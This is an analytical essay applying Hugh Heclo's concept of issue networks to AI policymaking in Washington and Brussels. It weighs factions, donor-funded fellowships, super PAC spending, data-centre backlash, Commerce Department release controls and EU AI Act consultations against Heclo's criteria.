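# Hugh Heclo's Issue Networks and the AI Policy Community

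## What did Hugh Heclo mean by an issue network?

An issue network is a large, shifting set of people who follow the same public policy problem, know one another through it, and try to influence what government does about it. Political scientists contrast it with an older picture of Washington, in which closed alliances of agencies, congressional committees and lobbies make policy. The many think tanks, AI companies, funders and advocacy groups now involved in AI policy in Washington and Brussels look like an obvious example. But no published study appears to have applied the term to them by name, so applying it means relying on Heclo's original criteria and on research done for other purposes.

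Those criteria come from Hugh Heclo, an American political scientist who studied the upper levels of the federal government and later held a chair at George Mason University. His book *A Government of Strangers* (Heclo, 1977) describes, largely in the participants' own words, how political appointees try to gain control of the bureaucracy and how career officials respond. *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (Heclo, 1978) extends the analysis to the people who surround those officials. The essay appeared in *The New American Political System*, a collection Anthony King edited for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

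### The iron triangle

Most observers in the 1970s thought that iron triangles controlled policy in Washington. An iron triangle is a stable, closed alliance of an executive agency, a congressional committee and an interest group, all of which gain from the same programme. According to *The Relationship Between Politics and Administration*, a textbook chapter that reprints Heclo's essay, members of Congress pass laws that favour the programme, officials carry them out and get bigger budgets, and the lobbies repay helpful members with campaign money and other support. The usual result, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iron Triangles*, is rules and decisions that protect and promote the regulated industry.

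Heclo's classic example is the Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that builds dams, levees and harbours. The Corps wanted projects to build, members of congressional committees wanted them in their districts, and local businesses and landowners wanted the water, flood protection and trade. Few other people had a reason to pay attention. A president might try to intervene, but hardly anyone expected him to win in the long run.

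Heclo thought this picture was "disastrously incomplete" rather than wrong. It rested largely on early studies of farming, water and public works, and it led people to look for a few powerful actors. He thought it was nearly impossible to name the dominant actors for a great many of the policies that government had taken up over the previous twenty years, and gave abortion, income redistribution and energy as examples. He borrowed the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's line that "new policies create new politics". As government grew, each new programme created more people with a stake in it and more intermediaries to manage it.

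### Four contrasts

Heclo described issue networks as almost the reverse of iron triangles. Four of the differences are concrete enough to use as tests of any policy field.

| Test | Iron triangle | Issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Few, and the same ones for years | Many, with people constantly coming and going |
| Control | The partners together dominate a narrow programme | No one is visibly in charge |
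| Motive | Direct economic gain for each partner | Commitment to the issue, with material interest often secondary |
| Boundary | Closed to outsiders | Hard to tell where the network stops |

Heclo included a very wide range of participants, from the vocal few who turn up at local planning hearings to the famous professor whom the White House quietly telephones for an opinion. To join, a newcomer has to follow the problem, read and talk about it, and try to act on it. Formal training matters less than knowing the debate in detail. Heclo called people with this knowledge policy activists, and those who rise to lead them policy politicians, whose particular skill is using other experts.

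Heclo wrote that no one is in charge of an issue network "as far as one can tell", but failing to find a dominant actor does not show that none exists. Later researchers tried to settle the question by measuring who is at the centre of lobbying networks.

Motive is even harder to observe, and testing for it rarely gives a clear result in practice, because a lobbyist can sincerely believe what her employer pays her to argue. Heclo did not say that money is absent, and he expected to find powerful interest groups inside the networks, but he reversed the usual order of explanation. In the standard models of politics and economics, people's interests determine where they stand on an issue. Members of a network instead persuade one another that the issue *is* their interest. Some members have more modest aims. The head of one group that had just moved to Washington said it had come to "minimize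 our surprises".

Only part of an issue network may be active at any time. Heclo's example was health, where he saw different groups concerned with controlling costs, designing insurance, nutrition and prepaid plans. The insurance designers might work almost alone for a while, then discover that earlier efforts to control costs had set precedents for any new insurance scheme, or that the fight over federal money for abortions could wreck it. European political scientists later put open issue networks at one end of a scale and small, stable policy communities at the other.

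### Shared knowledge without agreement

Heclo defined an issue network as a shared-knowledge group concerned with some problem of public policy. In his view, knowledge holds the members together, though they do not share an employer or a goal. He distinguished this kind of group from three others that people might confuse with it.

A shared-attention group is a public, meaning people who have noticed the same thing. Members of a network also draw on the same information and roughly agree on what counts as knowing something about the policy. A shared-action group is a coalition, whose members have agreed to do something together. A shared-belief group is a conventional interest organisation, whose members want the same outcome. A network may become either of these, but it need not. Two specialists who disagree about whether to deregulate the price of natural gas belong to the same network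 as long as each can follow the other's argument and feels obliged to answer it.

Heclo expected bitter disagreement within issue networks, so it is not evidence that no network exists. A better sign would be that the people involved have no common terms in which to argue.

Heclo tied the importance of knowledge to a change in what people expected of government. He wrote that the main difficulty had once been doing what was right, which required giving an executive enough power, but by the 1970s it was knowing what was right. Since nobody knew for certain, officials had to go through the process of consulting people who were thought to know, or who at least had a lasting concern with the subject.

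### The Carter energy plan

Heclo's best example of an issue network in action is energy policy. President Jimmy Carter's administration worked out its first energy proposal among experts with close ties to people who cared about conservation. It soon became clear that the planners had largely bypassed specialists in macroeconomic policy. The administration amended the plan at the last minute before sending it to Congress, and leading economists and the journalists who covered them noticed the changes.

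Congress then took it up, and some tried to present the matter as a familiar contest between the big oil companies and consumers. That failed because people kept raising other concerns. Tax reformers saw a tax question, nuclear power specialists had their own analyses, and civil rights groups wanted to know about jobs. The list of concerns grew longer than the original planners had imagined.

Carter had called the energy effort the moral equivalent of war, and it needed people who would act together. Many participants knew a great deal about energy, but nobody could quickly form them into a coalition, let alone convince them all that the country faced an emergency. The newcomers also had little reason to leave the debate after stating their views, because almost any change to the plan affected something they cared about.

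### Networks on top of triangles

Heclo thought it foolish to suggest that networks would replace the iron triangles. He saw networks as an overlay of new people and arguments that made the triangles less predictable and sometimes spread into them. For example, a small circle of insiders had run social security quietly for a generation, until it became a matter of public controversy. Environmental campaigners drew the Army Corps of Engineers into their fights, and the consumer movement did the same to what he called the "traffic safety establishment". Heclo expected that if any group took over, it would be the activists, not the scientists and technicians many people had long feared.

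Much of an iron triangle can survive after an issue network forms around it, as a later case shows. Sims (1998), in *The Politics of Fat*, studied the National School Lunch Program, which Congress made permanent in 1946 to feed children and to find buyers for farm produce. The Department of Agriculture ran the program, agriculture committees had a large say in it, and beef and dairy producers followed it closely. By the 1990s, nutritionists, consumer advocates and professional bodies were also involved. They could cite the government's own dietary guidelines, which from 1990 advised getting no more than 30 percent of calories from fat, and studies showing that school lunches exceeded that limit.

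The department began to reduce the fat in the food it donated, but in their first years low-fat beef patties made up only 5 percent of the ground beef in the programme. Although the advocates had changed the argument, the exchange with farmers continued, and schools still had to accept donated farm commodities to receive federal cash. Sims calls the groups involved "advocacy coalitions", which the textbook chapter treats as much the same idea as an issue network. By Heclo's definitions they are different, because a coalition is a shared-action group.

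### What government gains

Heclo saw advantages in the new arrangement. It suited voters, who were paying less attention to party and more to issues. The parties could no longer supply enough capable people for government jobs, and people who had risen by knowing a subject could fill them. They were also easy to dismiss without much political damage, which Heclo considered useful when nobody really knew how to solve the problems.

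He also thought that networks connected Congress with the executive branch, as reformers had long hoped disciplined parties would. The new type of congressional aide was an expert in using experts, much like officials in the executive branch. Aides and officials worked for different clients and often disagreed, but on energy they shared a language for the main points of contention, whatever they thought about gas prices, so they could at least argue about the same thing.

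Finally, Heclo argued that networks gave political executives room to manoeuvre, so their skill could now affect the result. An appointee has little choice but to go along with a single closed alliance, but can split up and recombine dozens of groups. A secretary of labor has to listen to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, but can also listen to minority groups that want jobs, local officials who run the programmes, or workers worried about safety. When William Coleman was secretary of transportation, he had to decide whether to allow landings by Concorde, the supersonic airliner. He held public hearings, which brought in people from outside the two camps that had been repeating set positions to each other.

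### What democracy loses

Heclo's main worry about issue networks governing was legitimacy. Political appointees have only a second-hand mandate, from the president or Congress. As they identify more closely with a network of specialists, they move further from everyone else. A typical appointee, he wrote, speaks to one association after another and almost never has to listen to an ordinary member of the public.

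Heclo gave four reasons, which he labeled complexity, consensus, confidence and closure, why the habits of a network conflict with democratic politics. Elections work by reducing complicated matters to a few choices that most people can understand, but network members earn their reputations by finding complications in what looked simple and insisting that their colleagues deal with them. Politicians look for agreement, often by trading one issue against another. To an activist who wants the right answer, such a trade seems impure, such as opponents of abortion joining forces with supporters of nuclear arms control.

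Voters expect leaders to be confident but keep some doubts themselves. In an issue network, the followers are the firm believers and the leaders hedge. A leader who claims credit seems not to understand how complex the policy is, and one who spreads blame threatens people he or she needs. Debates are also harder to end in a network than in an election, where a vote settles them, because specialists can always produce another study and the biggest rewards go to whoever overturns the accepted view.

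Heclo thought better communication would not help. When citizens hear more experts making more sophisticated claims and counterclaims, they tend to concede everything and believe nothing, a reaction he called the "everything causes cancer" syndrome. As evidence, he cited a question from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research on whether almost all the people running the government were smart, or whether quite a few of them "don't seem to know what they are doing". In 1964, 28 percent chose the second answer. The figure rose to 45 percent in 1970, dipped to 42 percent in 1972 and was 52 percent in 1976.

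The rise is large, but we can infer little about its cause from the survey. Seventeen of the 24 points came by 1970, in years that included the escalation of the Vietnam War, and Watergate followed. Heclo granted that many factors were at work and claimed only that networks were bound to make the problem worse. The survey results are consistent with that claim but don't test it.

Issue networks are also harder for a president to manage than iron triangles. A president can win over the members of an iron triangle by giving them some of the material benefits they want, but that does not work on an activist who thinks a policy is wrong. Dismissing an appointee does not help much, since the replacement will probably come from the same network. Heclo saw three options for a president, all of them bad. Appointing loyalists to run departments brings accusations of politicising the bureaucracy and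 leaves the loyalists exposed. Building up rival expertise looks like a power grab and overloads the White House with staff. Leaving matters to the department heads, as he thought Carter had done, puts the president under the specialists' control.

Heclo pointed to the three cabinet members who were Carter's own men. Andrew Young came under heavy pressure to resign within months, Bert Lance left after half a year, and Griffin Bell had a difficult confirmation and then faced calls to resign. Three cases from one administration are weak evidence, since cabinet members can run into trouble for reasons unrelated to issue networks.

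The last problem was accountability. Specialists who take public office act with the authority of the whole government and in everyone's name, on plans that may make sense only to other specialists. They never face the voters, so the president and Congress have to answer for them. With presidents constrained and Congress hiring its own policy specialists, Heclo rated the chances of a democratically responsible executive as poor at best. He later wrote in *Hyperdemocracy* that the political system had become hypersensitive to the public's opinions and anxieties, which is hard to reconcile with appointees who hardly ever meet the public.

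### An early test

Heclo thought the new groups probably would not settle back into triangles, though he allowed that the commotion might pass and that they might. Government already had so many policies that each new one would disturb others and rouse the people who watched over them.

Gais, Peterson and Walker (1984) took up the question six years later in *Interest Groups, Iron Triangles and Representative Institutions in American National Government*. They began with Carter's farewell address of January 1981, in which he blamed his troubles on a fragmentation of power that special interests had exploited. His explanation is close to the iron-triangle account, in which organised groups and their allies in Congress and the agencies defend narrow interests against the president. Heclo, looking at the same presidency, had instead seen activists who would not give up their causes in return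 for favours.

The three used a survey of interest groups to get beyond anecdote. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, describes what appears to be the same survey, conducted by mail in 1980 and 1981 among voluntary associations that were open to members and concerned with national policy. The groups had offices in Washington, according to the archive record for the data, *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States*. The questions covered how the groups had raised money to get started, what benefits they offered members and how they lobbied.

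The design, a survey of associations across national policy, was a clear improvement on the evidence behind the iron triangle because it could cover fields that nobody had chosen for the close ties within them. Gais and colleagues point out that the earlier evidence was old and came from selected fields. J. Leiper Freeman had studied the Bureau of Indian Affairs from 1928 to the late 1940s, and Arthur Maass had studied the Army Corps of Engineers in the 1940s.

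Gais and colleagues draw some of their evidence from Congress, and it supports Heclo. In the 1960s the Agriculture Committee was the most conservative committee in the House. By about 1980 its politics were close to those of the chamber as a whole, and it had a subcommittee for consumer relations and nutrition, chaired by a Democrat from Brooklyn. Scholars had based the triangle model partly on farm policy, so a wider range of interests there is stronger evidence against the model than it would be elsewhere. Gais and colleagues also cite the political scientist Paul Light, who found that presidents increasingly faced issues, such as energy and welfare reform, that made them many more enemies than supporters.

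This is good evidence on participants and boundary, two of the four tests. It is weaker on control and motive, because a new subcommittee shows that other interests had gained a place but not who prevailed or why they took part. The survey also went only to associations with members, whereas Heclo's networks included individuals such as professors and well-read congressional aides. Its questions about funding, benefits and lobbying can show how crowded a field has become and how its groups are funded, but not whether the people in it share the knowledge that, by Heclo's definition, makes them a network.

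## Does AI policymaking in Washington fit his description?

Most AI policymaking in Washington fits Heclo's description of an issue network, but one important part of the executive branch does not. The test on participants is the easiest to apply, because the field is so crowded that journalists and campaigners publish guides to it. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the radio network NPR, describes a range of competing voices, not two opposing sides. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts them into six groups. Kate Gage writes from the advocacy side, as director of the Higher Ground Institute, and people in other camps might group the voices differently.

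| Faction | Main concern | Members, backers or role |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding state laws | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| AI Safety | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Anthropic and its staff; the funder Coefficient Giving |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | Some influence, but no election spending |
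| AI Populists | Who controls AI | Teachers' unions, technology workers, Democratic donors |
| MAGA Populists | Child safety, data centres, the power of big technology companies | Voters and politicians in Donald Trump's own movement |
| Pragmatists | The wording of bills | Work on legislation, not campaigns |

Schneier had earlier counted three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Gage may be dividing the community more finely, so new organisations are better evidence that people keep joining it. Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), was launched in August 2025. Its rival, Public First, followed some months later. Before the 2026 midterms, former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum, which planned to send its own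 fellows to brief lawmakers, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*.

People also move between the older institutions. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traces the career of Jason Matheny, whom Heclo would have recognised as a policy politician. Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. He later ran RAND, a much larger think tank, and in 2023 joined the trust that oversees the AI lab Anthropic.

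### How a fellowship places staff in government

Some specialists enter government through fellowships that private donors pay for. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the scheme that has drawn the most criticism. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which passes on Horizon's call for applicants, sets out the steps:

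1. Candidates apply by the end of August. Horizon interviews them, checks references, sets a short paid work test and makes most of its offers by the end of November.
2. From January to March, fellows train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then spend a weekend meeting specialists in Washington.
3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices decide whom they want.
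4. Most fellows start work in the summer. Horizon pays them $130,000 a year, or at least $190,000 for senior fellows, while the host office directs their work. The post lasts a year, and some fellows stay for a second.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay people who work in Congress or a federal agency. The office gets an expert for free, and the fellowship can lead to a career in policy. By Horizon's count, more than 90 percent of its alumni go on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

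In 2023 Politico found that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon the year before and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a data-driven philanthropic movement concerned about AI causing human extinction. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

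Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

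Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it added that it did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot also argued that government lacked technical staff and needed them partly to avoid being at the mercy of corporate lobbyists. He hoped that offices would one day have enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

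Congress does lack expertise in technology. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild the technology think tank it had until 1995. But fellows can supply expertise and still bring their funder's priorities with them. Politico showed that the fellows were well placed, but it did not show that any of them had changed a bill. The senators' offices that replied said that senators or senior staff made the decisions.

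The scheme has grown since then. By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest group yet. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the Commerce and Defense departments and the White House. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, as Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy individuals, so the filings don't show the original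 donor.

TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also support fellows in Congress. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026, and its *Where They're Serving* lists hosts as far apart politically as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. These programs are not entirely separate, since Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

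The argument over funding has also reached journalism. Crozier (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about the harms of AI, which is a looser tie than funding from Anthropic itself. The September report, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, also discusses the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in other newsrooms. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, had answered a similar charge in 2025, telling the Examiner that Tarbell "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" (Washington Examiner, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*).

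### Conviction and material interest

Campaign finance records offer a partial check on people's motives, because they show who paid.

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to Gage, who used a tracker of federal filings. Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million of that, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That figure counts donations, whether or not the groups had spent them. The report also counts Anthropic as part of the industry, while the tracker puts the network Anthropic supports on the safety side.

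Material interest is easiest to see on the industry-aligned side. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. All of them stand to lose if regulation holds AI companies back. They may also believe their own argument that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

The safety side is harder to interpret because one of its main backers is an AI lab. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, so this gift does not explain the super PACs' spending. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

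Some critics doubt the labs' motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are burning through their investors' money. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, accused leading AI companies of stoking fear to sway policy, according to *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026).

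The best evidence for conviction comes from the labs' employees. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Slower development would presumably cost many of them money. Employees who gave to the populists' Guardrails Alliance were also spending money to oppose their own industry. In September its largest single donor was an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000, according to Gage.

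### How data centres brought residents in

In 2023 people in Washington argued mostly about AI models, including whether to license them and which of their harms mattered most. Many residents came to the subject through data centres, which house the computers that train and run the models. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and often water, and people worried about their bills and surroundings.

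Utah had one of these fights. Alex Roark, founder of the American Innovation Policy Forum, told Axios that developers proposed a giant data centre there the same month the governor asked residents to save water during a heat wave. A photograph in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) shows demonstrators protesting against a data centre at the State Capitol in May 2026. Roark said that the project's backers later scaled back their plans, and he blamed them for leaving the community out of the discussion.

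By then the opposition was national and came from both parties. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. Gage reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans opposed having one nearby, and that 75 projects worth $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were probably more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they were already strong, so these results may overstate how one-sided opinion is across the country. The issue also reached national races. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat against Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's network had spent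 at least $3.2 million to support Graham.

Some residents now also raise questions that specialists argue about. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbours asked their representative, Analilia Mejia, about data centres and about "recursively self-improving" machines, meaning AI systems that build better versions of themselves. These neighbours fit Heclo's account of how newcomers join a network, because they had followed the problem, learned some of its vocabulary and taken it to someone in government.

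The same backlash has brought established campaigners new allies. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Both men had endorsed a declaration on AI policy. The newspaper noted that such allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

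This resembles what happened to Carter's energy plan, when newcomers turned an argument about energy into one about taxes and jobs as well. Residents have made AI policy partly about water and electricity bills, and they are just as hard to unite in a coalition. Construction unions want the work of building data centres, and some AI Populists think data centres are the wrong issue to fight over.

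The main difference is that the energy newcomers had to argue their case in Congress, where debate could go on indefinitely, while opponents of data centres could settle a local question by voting, which requires no knowledge of AI policy. Most of those voters are probably what Heclo called a shared-attention group, although he would have counted the few who spoke at planning hearings as members of the network.

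Even committed participants do not always share a vocabulary. Gage points out that one camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, another to mean preventing discrimination and a third to mean protecting children. The Tech Right hears the word as cover for companies that want rules written in their favour. The camps can still argue about the same proposal, such as whether federal law should override state AI laws, and they know what their opponents want from it, so these differences do not count against there being a network.

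### Who is in charge?

No camp has been dominant for long. In 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley took up a proposal, supported by several safety-minded researchers, to license AI developers. The next year, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path", according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024).

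The Tech Right then lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to sue states over such laws. By September 2026, House members of both parties were pressing their leaders for AI safeguards, FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*.

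Money did not give anyone control of the elections either. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general-election races and lost all three. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. The populist groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance listed 11 targets between them, with Senator Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists, and all 11 lost. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the populists' targets were Republicans. A Democratic wave alone would also produce Public First's split record.

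A Democratic primary in New York avoids that problem, since the wave could not favour one Democrat over another. Safety groups spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill, and an affiliate of Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39 percent to 35. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but there were eight candidates, and Michael Bloomberg had spent about $10 million supporting Lasher, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI.

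The Commerce Department's actions are the strongest evidence against an open network. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licence requirement, but on 12 June the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to a video caption in Baeza Garcia's article, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the legal analysis site Lawfare treated the result as licensing in practice.

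Only a few companies have models advanced enough for this arrangement, and outsiders can't easily find out its terms. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Fellows, think tanks and campaigners can comment on it, but there is little sign that they help decide whether a model is released.

The arrangement looks like private bargaining between a regulator and the companies it regulates, which may or may not amount to capture. It is not an iron triangle, because no congressional committee exchanges favours with the department and the labs, and the department seriously harmed one of the companies. It is also only a few months old, while the triangles Heclo described lasted for decades.

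Defence procurement may be similarly closed, but the evidence is thin. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that Amodei was due to meet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Four days later it reported that Trump had said a deal for military use of Anthropic's technology was still possible. Talks at that level would exclude most of the people in the network. They would not suggest an iron triangle either, because the president is directly involved, and presidents usually had little success against Heclo's triangles.

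### The result on each test

**Participants:** AI policy passes clearly. New groups keep arriving, and both parties' offices take on fellows.

Heclo wrote that no one in an issue network is clearly in control. That describes AI policymaking in Congress and elections, where each side has won and lost, but not decisions about releasing the most advanced models, which may matter more than any bill Congress has yet considered.

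It is unclear whether the participants' motives fit Heclo's description. Employees who ask for slower development are more likely acting from conviction than for money, but the biggest donors on the industry-aligned side have money at stake, and so does Anthropic.

AI policymaking fits Heclo's description of a network with unclear boundaries, since a dispute over water in Utah can become part of AI policy. But joining the public argument does not get anyone into the Commerce Department's talks with the AI labs.

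## Does AI policymaking in Brussels fit his description?

AI policymaking in Brussels resembles an issue network while the European Union is collecting opinions, but a much smaller group settles the wording of the law. European political scientists describe such differences with a scale that runs from issue networks to policy communities, whose members depend on one another. R. A. W. Rhodes and David Marsh published the best-known version of the scale in 1992, in a book on British government.

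| Feature | Policy community | Issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Very few, who deliberately exclude some groups | Many |
| Interests | Mainly economic or professional | The whole range of those affected |
| Contact | Frequent, on everything to do with the policy | Varies in frequency and intensity |
| Continuity | Members, values and results last | Access changes a good deal |
| Agreement | Shared basic values | Some agreement, constant conflict |
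| Resources | Every member has something to exchange | Some members have little to offer |
| Power | Roughly balanced, and all members gain | Unequal, and one side's gain is another's loss |

A policy community, unlike an iron triangle, does not need a congressional committee, so the scale suits countries where civil servants deal directly with a few favoured groups. The row on resources matters most for Brussels. Members of a policy community can bargain because each has something the others need, but officials may consult members of an issue network and then ignore them.

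Sorting networks in this way may not explain anything. Dowding (1995), in *Model or Metaphor?*, argued that "policy community" and "issue network" are "merely labels" for differences that come from the people and organisations involved. One of his examples is a dispute over sea defences on the south-east coast of England. A local committee, whose members had all suffered in the 1953 floods, wanted the fullest protection. The agriculture ministry preferred cheaper schemes and refused grants for schemes it disagreed with. Since both sides had experts, knowledge mattered less than money and legal powers, and calling the participants a professional network adds little to that account.

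The best reply to Dowding is that Rhodes already had an explanation, which he called power dependence. Participants need money, information or legal authority from one another, and they try to get it without becoming dependent themselves. Dowding accepted that he had ignored this idea in earlier work, but noted that it did not appear in the index of either book Marsh and Rhodes had edited using the model. His objection still applies to anyone who uses the labels alone. To explain what happened in Brussels, we also need to know what each participant had that lawmakers wanted.

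### Who writes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, amend the draft and must agree on a single text. They usually do this in trilogues, private meetings between negotiators from the three institutions. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, cites data from 1999 to 2007 in which Parliament passed 96 percent of trilogue deals unchanged.

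The Commission has too few specialists to judge a technology like AI without outside help, so it turns to companies, trade associations, consultancies, academics and NGOs. They supply technical information and get access to officials in return. In 2018, three years before proposing the AI Act, the Commission appointed an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, counts 37 of the group's 56 experts as representatives of the technology industry.

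SOMO blames the group's membership for the Commission's decision to treat AI largely as a product safety issue, with private standards bodies filling in the details. The industry members may well have encouraged that choice, but the EU also had a legal reason for it, because its power to pass such a law comes mainly from its responsibility for the single market.

Counting the organisations in Brussels can overstate how many interests they represent. During talks on an earlier law, the Digital Markets Act, a group called the Connected Commerce Council sent members of Parliament a letter with voting recommendations on behalf of small businesses. When journalists contacted those businesses, most did not remember signing it. Google had funded the group's EU work, and the group says it disclosed this partnership on its website.

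The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying also rose, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to figures from the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025). These totals cover all digital policy, including consumer law and telecommunications, so they do not show how much companies spent on lobbying about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI lab Mistral had all recently begun lobbying in Brussels.

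### What organisations wanted from the AI Act

An early German study, *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, covers a period when people were still working out what AI policy was about. Lemke, Trein and Varone coded 6,421 statements made between 2017 and 2019 in parliament, newspapers and a government consultation. Most speakers treated AI as technology policy, but the debate was otherwise fragmented. The health ministry, for example, talked only about health.

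From February to June 2020, the Commission ran a public consultation on its plans for AI, asking everyone the same questions, and received 1,216 contributions. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of them, leaving out private citizens, organisations based outside the EU and anonymous respondents. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about the dangers of AI and six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. Answers ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

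| Type of organisation | Submissions | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted looser rules, but they still scored well above the middle of the scale. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where companies had more to gain from loose rules.

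That pattern fits poorly with Heclo's view that members of a network worked out their interests by arguing with one another, because an organisation's type partly predicted its position. The high scores also need some caution, because respondents were rating the Commission's own list of dangers and remedies. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation emphasised concerns more than opportunities. The answers came more than two years before ChatGPT, so they are of little use for understanding the fight over general-purpose models.

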